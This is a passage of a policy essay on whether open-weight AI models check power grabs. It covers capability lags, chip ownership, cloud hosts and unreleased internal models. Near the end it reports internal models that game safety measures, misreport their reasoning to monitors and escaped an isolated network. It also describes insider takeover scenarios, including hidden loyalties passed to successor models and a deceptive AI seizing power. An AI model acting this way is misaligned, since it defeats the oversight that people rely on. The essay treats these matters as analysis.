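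Open models may have lost some ground since. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had ever recorded, and it warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match them. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that when the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, it set a new high for open models but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. In October, Epoch's Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

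The lag also differs between other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning. It also includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, so people who use only their own computers are further behind than those who can rent a server. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with closed rivals. Kimi K3 led at building web pages and nearly tied at command-line work. It did worst in professional knowledge work, where it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means that graders comparing the two head-to-head would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Developers ran most of these tests on their own models.

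Of these, professional work is probably the closest to the legal and strategic analysis that opponents of a power grab would need. None of these studies estimates the lag for persuasion or political strategy.

### How much a few months are worth

How much stronger the leading model is depends on the speed of progress as well as the lag in months. If capability doubles every D months and the best open model is L months behind, the leader is L/D doublings ahead, so its capability is 2^(L/D) times as great.

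METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones and that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open one can do tasks of about 7 hours.

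Mozilla also estimates that the task length of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, because Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction and the later hacking results show no sign of open models catching up.

The table shows the leader's advantage for several lags and doubling times. A doubling time of 0.4 months represents a world where AI systems do the research and progress is ten times as fast as with a doubling time of 4 months.

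| Lag of the best open model | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 0.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 181 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 2.8 times | 32,768 times |
| 9 months | 3.1 times | 4.8 times | about 5.9 million times |

Suppose the best open model can finish tasks that take a person one working day. If the leader is ahead by a factor of 2, its model can finish two-day tasks. If the factor is 1,024, its model can finish projects that would take one person about four years.

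The enormous factors in the table apply only if the leader speeds up and its followers do not. If AI made everyone's research ten times faster, a lag of 4 months might shrink to 0.4 months, and the leader would again be ahead by a factor of 2. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether followers would have the same help from AI, which the table does not show.

Task length is also only a proxy for power. A group whose AI can do two-day tasks is not twice as likely to overthrow a government as one whose AI can do one-day tasks. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, while a takeover also requires people to obey, or at least not resist. The number of copies each side can run also matters, so a leader with far more chips could be far ahead even if both sides had the same model.

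### When a weaker model is good enough

For some defensive work, a stronger model adds little once a model is good enough to do the job. An opposition lawyer who wants to know what a bill would do to the courts needs a model that can correctly read the bill and the laws it amends. A programmer who repairs a security flaw shuts out everyone who relied on it, however good their AI is. Hugging Face's investigation with GLM 5.2 in July was work of this kind.

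The research firm RedMonk applies the same idea to business use. According to @IT, RedMonk thinks raw capability matters less than whether a model is good enough for practical work. It uses the closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard for this and concludes that open models reached it between April and July 2026. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis similarly considered Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and multi-step tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*).

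A power grab, unlike most business tasks, involves an opponent who can make the task harder. A defender whose model finds every security flaw that the best AI could find months ago may still miss one that the newest AI finds, and the attacker needs only one. A lagging model is probably also a disadvantage in political strategy, because a plan has to beat the other side's plan. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

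Attackers can also benefit when a better model would add little. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The defenders had already found and fixed the flaws and needed to deliver the fixes faster, so a better model would not have helped them much.

A trailing model is also much more useful against a slow takeover than against a sudden one. Suppose a president spends three years dismantling the checks on his office, and open models are six months behind the leader. After six months, his opponents would have a model as good as the one he started with. He would have a better one by then, but they would never be more than six months behind, and they could use their models to respond to every new law he proposed. In a coup that ends within a day, the defenders can use only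 the models they already have.

### Delay as time to prepare

A lag is useful for some purposes. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In a 2025 essay she argued that governments cannot realistically stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and that trying to would require authoritarian measures. She thinks society should use the buffer to strengthen its defences.

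Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) was reporting that open models had caught up. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and in simulated tests simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. By this account, defenders had a head start of five months at most. Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 is still somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, in which case they had longer. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of an open one.

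Five months is enough time to find flaws but may not be enough to fix them everywhere. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports his argument, since attackers could have reached users before the fixes did, even though the developers had them ready.

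The adaptation buffer has a serious drawback for power grabs. Toner was writing about misuse after a capability spreads, but a would-be usurper may have it before then. While Anthropic's chosen defenders prepared, the company had a hacking tool that few others could match. A longer lag gives hospitals more time to prepare for criminals, but it also gives an ambitious insider more time to act, so no lag in hacking capability protects well against both. For legal analysis and political strategy, outsiders pose less danger, so a short lag is mostly an advantage.

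### How a short lead could become permanent

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI took over AI research. A laboratory whose models could replace its researchers would run many copies of the models to find better training methods. The next model would be a better researcher, and progress would speed up again. A competitor four months behind would start the same process four months later, when the leader was already improving much faster.

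Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives reasons to expect such an acceleration. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three, by Anthropic's informal estimate. Together these have an effect similar to increasing training computation more than thirtyfold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, Forethought expects total research effort to grow far faster and to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

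Courts and parliaments would not speed up to match faster progress. Forethought imagines the last century compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose a response. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month adaptation buffer would contain as much change as forty months do now, but a parliament would still have only four months to respond.

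This would not make the lead permanent by itself, because a follower who was still free to work could catch up if progress eventually slowed. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to do something its rivals could not reverse, such as taking control of the government that regulates them all. The danger is greatest if this takes less time than the followers need to catch up.

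The leader's speed is also limited. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho assumes for illustration that a new training run takes three months and notes that AI laboratories use most of their computation for experiments. If long training runs slowed followers, they would slow the leader too, and its capability could hardly double every 0.4 months. The table's most extreme factors therefore depend on the leader finding improvements that need no long training run and that followers cannot copy.

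Evidence from 2026 does not yet show a runaway leader. The best score on Epoch's general index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, without the upward bend that accelerating research should eventually produce. In April Ho wrote that the gains from using AI in AI research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though he expected that to change within a few years. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also closer to the leader at its release in November than Kimi K3 had been in July. But these measurements cover only public models, so an acceleration inside a laboratory would appear in them late. The jump in hacking ability in April also shows that one dangerous skill can improve suddenly while the general index rises steadily.

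### What open models learn from the leader

Open models stay within a few months of the frontier partly because their developers can use distillation, which means training on the answers that closed models give. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Several of China's leading labs dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

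Epoch AI examined how developers with little computing power compete. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, combined. Ho doubts that the smaller companies can make up for this by inventing better methods, since richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Smaller companies can copy known methods quite quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But richer companies can copy methods too. Ho thinks distillation is the only technique that clearly helps the poorer side more, and he estimates that it reduces the computation needed several times over.

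Distillation also takes relatively little data. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The copies are still weaker than the originals. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5% of the questions on a difficult science test correctly, while the largest version distilled into another model scored 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model also needs to learn from its own trial and error. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei similarly says that distillation can bring Chinese models "within a few months" of American ones but cannot make them equal.

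A rough calculation suggests that losing access to the leader's models could roughly double the lag. If effective training computation grows thirtyfold a year, as Forethought estimates, a tenfold shortage amounts to about eight months of progress. If distillation makes up for a factor of three, the remaining shortage amounts to about four months, which is close to the measured lag. The match is partly luck, because the tenfold figure compares companies' total spending, while the thirtyfold figure concerns individual models.

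Closed developers are making distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October and that companies are hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. The United States has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. These pressures are the reason for the estimate of a nine-month lag. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. One plausible reason is that closed services refuse most requests to write attacks, so followers have few examples to learn from.

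This dependence weakens open weights in the situation they are supposed to guard against. A laboratory leader who wanted exclusive access would stop selling the best models, and followers would lose their best source of training data just as the leader began to use those models against them. Followers would still have other ways to keep up. Researchers change jobs, people work harder to reproduce a result they know is possible, and a competing closed laboratory might continue to sell a model nearly as good. Withdrawing a popular product would also cost the leader revenue and warn everyone else. But a leader could avoid both by continuing to sell an older model and keeping its successors secret, and outsiders might not notice for months that better ones existed.

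## What a model is worth without chips, money and institutions

Even if anyone could download the model that the leading laboratory uses, the laboratory could still be far more powerful than everyone else. A model does nothing until someone runs it on chips, gives it information and acts on its answers.

*Profiting from Technological Innovation*, a 1986 paper by the economist David Teece, tries to explain why inventors often earn less from an invention than the companies that copy it. The British company EMI, for example, introduced the CT scanner in the United States in 1973. It lost its lead to competitors such as General Electric, which already had the sales and service staff that hospitals needed, and by 1981 EMI had left the business. Teece used the term complementary assets for what a company needs besides an invention to profit from it. If a patent or a secret prevents copying, the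 inventor can buy or hire these assets on good terms. If copying is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever already owns them, unless competitors can quickly buy or build the same things.

Publishing a model's weights makes the model about as easy to copy as possible. If Teece's reasoning also holds for political power, the advantage then goes to whoever has the scarce resources needed to turn a model's answers into control of a country. Open weights could end a laboratory's exclusive access to a model without making anyone else as powerful as the laboratory.

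### What a power grab needs besides a model

Chips are the most immediate need, and publishing a model's weights does not change who owns the chips. They also use a lot of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. Power stations and data centres take years to build, so a group that is short of computing power when a takeover begins will probably still be short of it when the takeover ends.

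Open weights save their users money, as the industry letter of July 2026 stressed, but most of the savings go to ordinary business customers, who have no particular role in resisting a takeover. The leading AI companies also remain very rich. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending.

Publishing a model does not give people access to the tax records, phone records and private messages that governments and large platforms hold. If a security service and an opposition party have the same model, only the security service can use it to search everyone's messages for signs of dissent. Open weights do make smaller collections of data more useful, because a law firm or newspaper can use a model to read confidential files without sending them to an AI company.

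Publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone robots or drones. An open model might help a small group design a weapon, but producing it in large numbers takes factories, materials and time, while a state already has an army.

Open weights affect distribution more than they affect any other asset. OpenAI has around a billion users, and its managers can change what all of them hear. If a strong model is public, other companies can build competing services on it, though the weights do not supply an audience. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights. But OpenRouter's customers are mainly software developers, so this is weak evidence about where the general public gets its answers. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached finished products less often than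 closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Developers named the cost of computing and infrastructure more often than any other obstacle.

Releasing a model's weights does not transfer legal authority. A president can order arrests and a court can declare them unlawful, whichever models they use. But many of the institutions that would have to stop a power grab have authority, members or public trust and lack only the AI. By Teece's reasoning, a freely copied model is worth most to organisations that already have the other assets. These include courts, legislatures, trade unions and opposition parties, but also a government that wants to stay in power illegally.

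### How many copies each side can run

An AI workforce needs computing power for every copy that is working. The number of copies an actor can run is its total computing throughput divided by what one copy needs:

N = T / t

T is the number of tokens per second that all the actor's chips can produce together, and t is the number per second that one copy must produce to do its job.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The published file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron, and the chips running the model must hold all of it in their fast memory, along with data on every conversation in progress. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a free program for running models, says that K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. On the older B200 chips, it needs at least 16, which means two servers. These are the minimums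 for running the model at all, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Spheron.

The cloud company Lambda tested K3 on 16 B200 chips. The chips handled 32 requests at once and generated 298 tokens a second in total, or about 9.3 for each request. If each request counts as one copy, each chip supports two copies.

| Holder | B200 chips | Tokens written per second | Copies at 9.3 tokens per second |
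|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper with two servers | 16 | 298 | 32 |
| A group of universities | 1,000 | about 18,600 | about 2,000 |
| A very large AI company | 1,000,000 | about 18.6 million | about 2 million |

The universities and the company have identical weights, but the company has a thousand times as many chips, so it can run a thousand times as many copies. The ratio would be the same if each copy had to work faster or slower, because that would change both sides' numbers by the same factor.

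In practice the gap would probably be wider, because large operators get more work out of each chip. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens per second per chip in its most efficient large installation. Lambda's two servers processed about 93 per chip, counting both input and output. The chips and workloads differed, so the comparison is rough, but a twentyfold difference is still large.

A holder with few chips can run a few fast copies instead of many slow ones. On 16 newer chips, vLLM's developers ran a single conversation with K3 at 118 tokens a second. They reached 370 by adding a small model that guesses the next few words for K3 to check. The higher speed is about 40 times that of each of Lambda's 32 copies, so a newspaper could get an urgent analysis quickly.

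### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch thinks smuggling could be significant but is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close the gap.

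Many of the companies that use the chips do not own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Laboratory | Computing power it used (H100-equivalents) | Likely range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Mostly its parent company |
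| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly its own |

By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, so Lambda's test ran a little under one copy of K3 per H100-equivalent. If OpenAI had used all its chips this way, it could have run about 1.5 million copies. But it used about half its computing for research, and K3 is far less capable than the human-level system that Forethought forecasts will have millions or billions of copies by 2030.

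David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that supposedly open AI leaves control with large companies. They granted that openness can make systems more transparent and let other people reuse and extend them, but pointed out that a few companies still control the computing power, data, skilled labour and many of the software tools for building models. Openness alone therefore does not create real competition or democratic control. They also argued that companies use the language of openness to influence regulation in their favour.

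Some of the evidence Widder, Whittaker and West cite is now out of date. In 2024 the best-known open models came from Meta, one of the five big owners of chips. By 2026 the strongest came from Chinese companies with far less computing power. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the Chinese company Moonshot can still earn money from its K3 model by selling access to it. A Swiss public consortium has also trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code, Mozilla reports. These cases show that smaller developers can produce useful open models, although the strongest Chinese models may owe part of their quality to distillation. What Widder, Whittaker and West wrote about computing power has held up, since the five companies' share of it has grown.

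Scott Alexander, who feared in 2015 that publishing AI would give careless people a decisive technology, has changed his mind for a related reason. He explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he and other critics had not known how much computing power AI would need. They imagined that an algorithm could leak and let anyone who had it act as a leading laboratory. Instead, people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it". This is slightly too strong, since users can fine-tune a model, but they cannot build its successor without a great many chips. Alexander finds this reassuring about misuse, but it weakens the argument that open weights protect against power grabs, because the public still depends on the laboratories' next release.

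### Renting, pooling and needing fewer chips

People can use chips without owning them. Of the five big owners, all except Meta run large cloud businesses that rent them out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five laboratories in the table used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog on 27 July that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at $3 per million tokens of input (Willison 2026). At that price, having K3 read a million words costs about $4.

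Rented capacity may become harder to get. Epoch found that rental prices had risen by about 30% during 2026, and it considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. In an illustration that it does not present as a forecast, Epoch supposes that the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. Growth at that pace would need enormous sums of money, but the illustration shows how the leaders could leave little for everyone else by outbidding them.

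Governments or universities could pool computing power in advance. At Lambda's rate, a public computer with 10,000 H100-equivalents could run roughly 9,000 copies of K3, which might be plenty for a country's courts, legislature, election authority and newspapers. It would have only about 0.6% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, far too little to build a competitive new model. Its value as a safeguard would depend largely on who ran it. If it answered to a minister, it would help protect against a power grab by the head of an AI company, but hardly against one by the minister's own government.

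Middle-sized states could be important holders of open weights, but few have many chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found AI chips in the public cloud centres of only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees open weights as one of the main ways for poorer countries to get AI of their own, because they can download smaller, already trained models and adapt them on ordinary servers.

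*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) adds that no supplier can take a model away from a government that has the weights. Grogan exaggerates how closely open models match closed ones, but this point holds even for a weaker model. A middle-sized state could host a service for journalists or opposition politicians whose own government had shut down the one they used, and several states could pool their chips if they trusted one another. But Grogan is interested in control by governments, and a government that no supplier can cut off is also free of the supplier's rules against abuse.

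Resistance may not need many copies. While also writing its answers, K3 read nearly 1,200 tokens a second on Lambda's two servers, or about 100 million tokens (around 75 million words) a day. A newspaper with two such servers could therefore check every bill, decree and public contract its government published. Electricity would not be an obstacle either, because the newspaper would need about as much power as 25 American homes. The servers' 16 chips use about a kilowatt each, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone.

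A thousand copies reading the same bill would find little that 32 had missed, so the company's two million copies give it little advantage in this kind of work. They are an advantage in work that grows with the number of people or machines involved. A regime needs a very large workforce to read everyone's messages or argue individually with every voter. Defenders would need one too if they tried to answer each voter or repair all the software that an attacker might exploit. A few servers could help people discover an attempted takeover and explain it to the public, but they could not match the work of a state that had automated its police and propaganda.

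### Whether cloud companies would become the point of control

If most people run open models on rented chips, a government can stop them without deleting any copies of the weights. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta own 71% of the world's AI computing power. Without Meta, the share is about 60%, and the other four companies use part of that themselves instead of renting it out. The June order against Anthropic had to reach one company, while an order against K3 would have to reach a few dozen hosts at most, and officials could easily find the largest.

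Moonshot also has some control over the hosts. Under K3's licence, a business that sells access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. If Moonshot refused to sign, perhaps on the orders of the Chinese government, many people would lose the most convenient way to use K3. The clause does not apply to a newspaper that runs K3 on its own servers for its own work.

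A host that sells K3 by the request sees the text of each request, so it can record or refuse it. A host that rents out whole machines usually knows less about the work, but it still knows who is paying and can switch the machines off. Gomes recommends confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that the host cannot read it. That would protect a journalist's secrets, but the host could still cut off her access.

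Gomes also wants chips that can prove what they are running, and limits on computing power for work without that proof. He intends these measures to protect against dangerous uses of open models, and he lists civil liberties among the problems designers would have to solve. In a power grab, whoever decided which work counted as approved could shut out an opposition party as well as a terrorist, possibly even on chips the party owned.

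The effect of the cloud companies' control depends on who is trying to take power. The head of a laboratory cannot order Microsoft or Amazon to drop a customer, though he might buy up the capacity the customer needs. If he runs OpenAI or Anthropic, he depends on cloud companies himself, and they could cut him off if they realised what he was doing and were willing to act. The leaders of Google, Meta and SpaceX are less vulnerable to being cut off, because their companies own both a laboratory and many chips.

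A head of state could order every host in the country to stop serving open models, and Anthropic's response in June suggests that companies would comply before contesting the order. People could still use foreign hosts until the government blocked connections to them. At the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power belonged to neither the five American companies nor Chinese ones. Much of that belongs to other cloud companies, which a government could find just as easily, but two servers fit in the machine room of a university, a hospital or a newspaper.

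Such machines would be much harder to shut down quickly, especially if hundreds of organisations had them. But an organisation cannot count on buying them once a crisis starts, when chips may be scarce and the government may be watching sales. Hugging Face's advice to have a model ready before an attack therefore applies to servers too. Organisations that can afford only one graphics card would have to accept a much weaker model. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on one card scores 23 points below the top model on a general index of ability.

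## Models that laboratories use only internally

An organisation with its own servers can run any model that a developer has published, but not one that the developer keeps internal. A company that publishes one model is not obliged to publish its next one, or even to disclose that it exists. A laboratory head who wanted to seize power would use the best model he had, so open weights protect people from him only if his internal models are not much better than the ones the public can download.

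Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that customers can buy, if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research.

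The wider definition suits power grabs better, because insiders can use a model in ways that customers cannot. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Employees may also be able to rewrite a system's standing instructions, connect it to private company code or let it start training runs. A chief executive and a customer may therefore have very different tools even if both use the same model. Publishing the model's weights would remove much of this difference, since outsiders could also train away the refusals, but it would not give them access to models the company had kept back.

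### How a few insiders could get ahead unseen

Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical takeover that begins with a reasonable precaution against leaks. A company has built a model much better than anything on sale, and lets only one executive and a few trusted researchers use it without restrictions. They may not intend to seize power at first, and may shift only gradually from company business to goals of their own.

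The group sets the model to work on AI research. In the report's illustration, better algorithms normally cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and the new model raises this yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. The company then makes a year's ordinary progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. The report calls this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it is only a doubling, since a ninefold gain equals two years of ordinary progress. Tripling the rate would make the yearly gain 27-fold, and what used to be a year's progress would take four months.

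When each model helps build the next, a company has a strong incentive to start using each new model as soon as it is ready, so staff have less and less time for testing. If an executive gave one model a hidden loyalty, that model could build the same loyalty into its successors.

Outsiders might not notice any of this. They can often see a company building data centres or buying chips, but they might miss better algorithms, which run on the chips it already has. Customers and researchers soon find out what a released model can do, but they can't test an internal one. By the time outsiders heard of such a model, the group could have used it to prepare a takeover and work out how to paralyse any response.

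At present, secrecy is the least plausible part of this scenario, because laboratory employees talk to outsiders. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The public also learned from the July attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had an unreleased model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. Secrecy would become much easier if AI systems replaced most of the researchers, because few people would be left who could talk.

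A plotter would also need a model that obeys him. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Some get around safety measures to score higher, and some misreport their reasoning to human monitors. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model broke out of its isolated network, according to *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk.

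A sensible executive would not trust such a model with a coup if he knew that it was deceiving him, but he might not know. Forethought thinks a coup that relied on a deceptive AI could succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the people who had launched it.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Laboratories have long used their models before releasing them, and in 2026 they also began to withhold some abilities from the public after release. The table gives the best-documented cases.

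| Model | Use inside the company | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI had it for six months before release | The model, in March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff used it widely in the later stages of its development | Nothing at first, as only selected defenders got access in April 2026; Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, followed in June |
| GPT-6 Astra | An internal version had solved open mathematical problems by 1 August 2026 | A version in early September that refuses advanced hacking requests |
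| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | OpenAI announced its results in September 2026 | Mathematical papers in October, but not the model |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted Astra, mainly because of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking risk under its safety rules, and said only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's November releases kept the division between a public Fable and a less restricted Mythos, and only verified organisations can buy Mythos 5.2. Anyone can therefore buy Anthropic's best general-purpose product, but Anthropic decides who gets access to its models' hacking abilities.

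Outsiders can estimate how long OpenAI had Astra before releasing it. On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least ten years. Willison noted on his blog that the results came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates Astra's release to the second week of September at the latest, so OpenAI's researchers had a version of it for at least a month before customers did.

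A laboratory can reveal a lot about a model's work while revealing little about the model, as OpenAI did with its unnamed model. In September OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from a test with roughly 4,000 problems, and most took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). OpenAI did not name the model or publish its prompts (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

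Some of the results were wrong, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Many others have computer-checked proofs, so the errors do not change the overall conclusion. Anthropic has a comparable internal model. One of its mathematicians used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities that maintain the proof-checking software said they had verified the proof.

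Nobody outside the companies has measured the gap in general ability between released and unreleased models. Mills's sources said the unreleased ones were far more powerful, but the sources were anonymous, and people worried about safety may have been more willing to talk.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, discloses more precise figures for how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score means better predictions. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The striking mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76.

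The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures show a further gap between GPT-6.2, released in November, and the company's next internal model. But perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although nearly three years of other improvements separate them. The figures therefore confirm that a gap exists but don't show how much more an insider could do with the internal model.

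The internal gap adds to the public lag. Epoch AI measures its average lag of about four months from a closed model's public release. If the laboratory's staff had already used that model for two months, an open model of the same strength would arrive six months after they first had it. With capability doubling every four months, the insiders' advantage would rise from 2 times to 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 times. The two-month head start is illustrative, but it fits the cases from 2026 fairly well.

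### How much AI research the internal models do

The head start matters more if the internal model speeds up work on its successor. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The measure is Anthropic's own, its models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Charnock and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, a fourfold average increase in staff productivity with Mythos Preview. Competitors waiting for the model could not get the same help from it.

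OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. It said in September that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements, though people still chose its research priorities. OpenAI's progress on log-perplexity accelerated steeply in 2026, which it attributes mainly to long-term research and spending on computation, and partly to automation. Pachocki thinks a surge of fundamental advances could come as soon as 2027.

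These figures fit an early stage of the process Stix and colleagues describe, in which AI does a fast-growing share of the work and people are still in charge. The figures come from companies that benefit from appearing far advanced, and nobody has independently checked them. Anthropic's figure is still worrying for anyone who relies on employees to expose a plot. If AI leads most of the research, fewer people will understand what the next model can do or how the company trained it.

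### Whether open models narrow the gap

Open models help outsiders estimate what laboratories' internal models can do. If a company with far less computing power publishes a model that can build complete attacks on software, legislators can be fairly sure that the richest laboratories could do so earlier. But this estimate is only a minimum. Nobody could have worked out from Kimi K3 in July that OpenAI would have a model solving hundreds of open mathematical problems by October.

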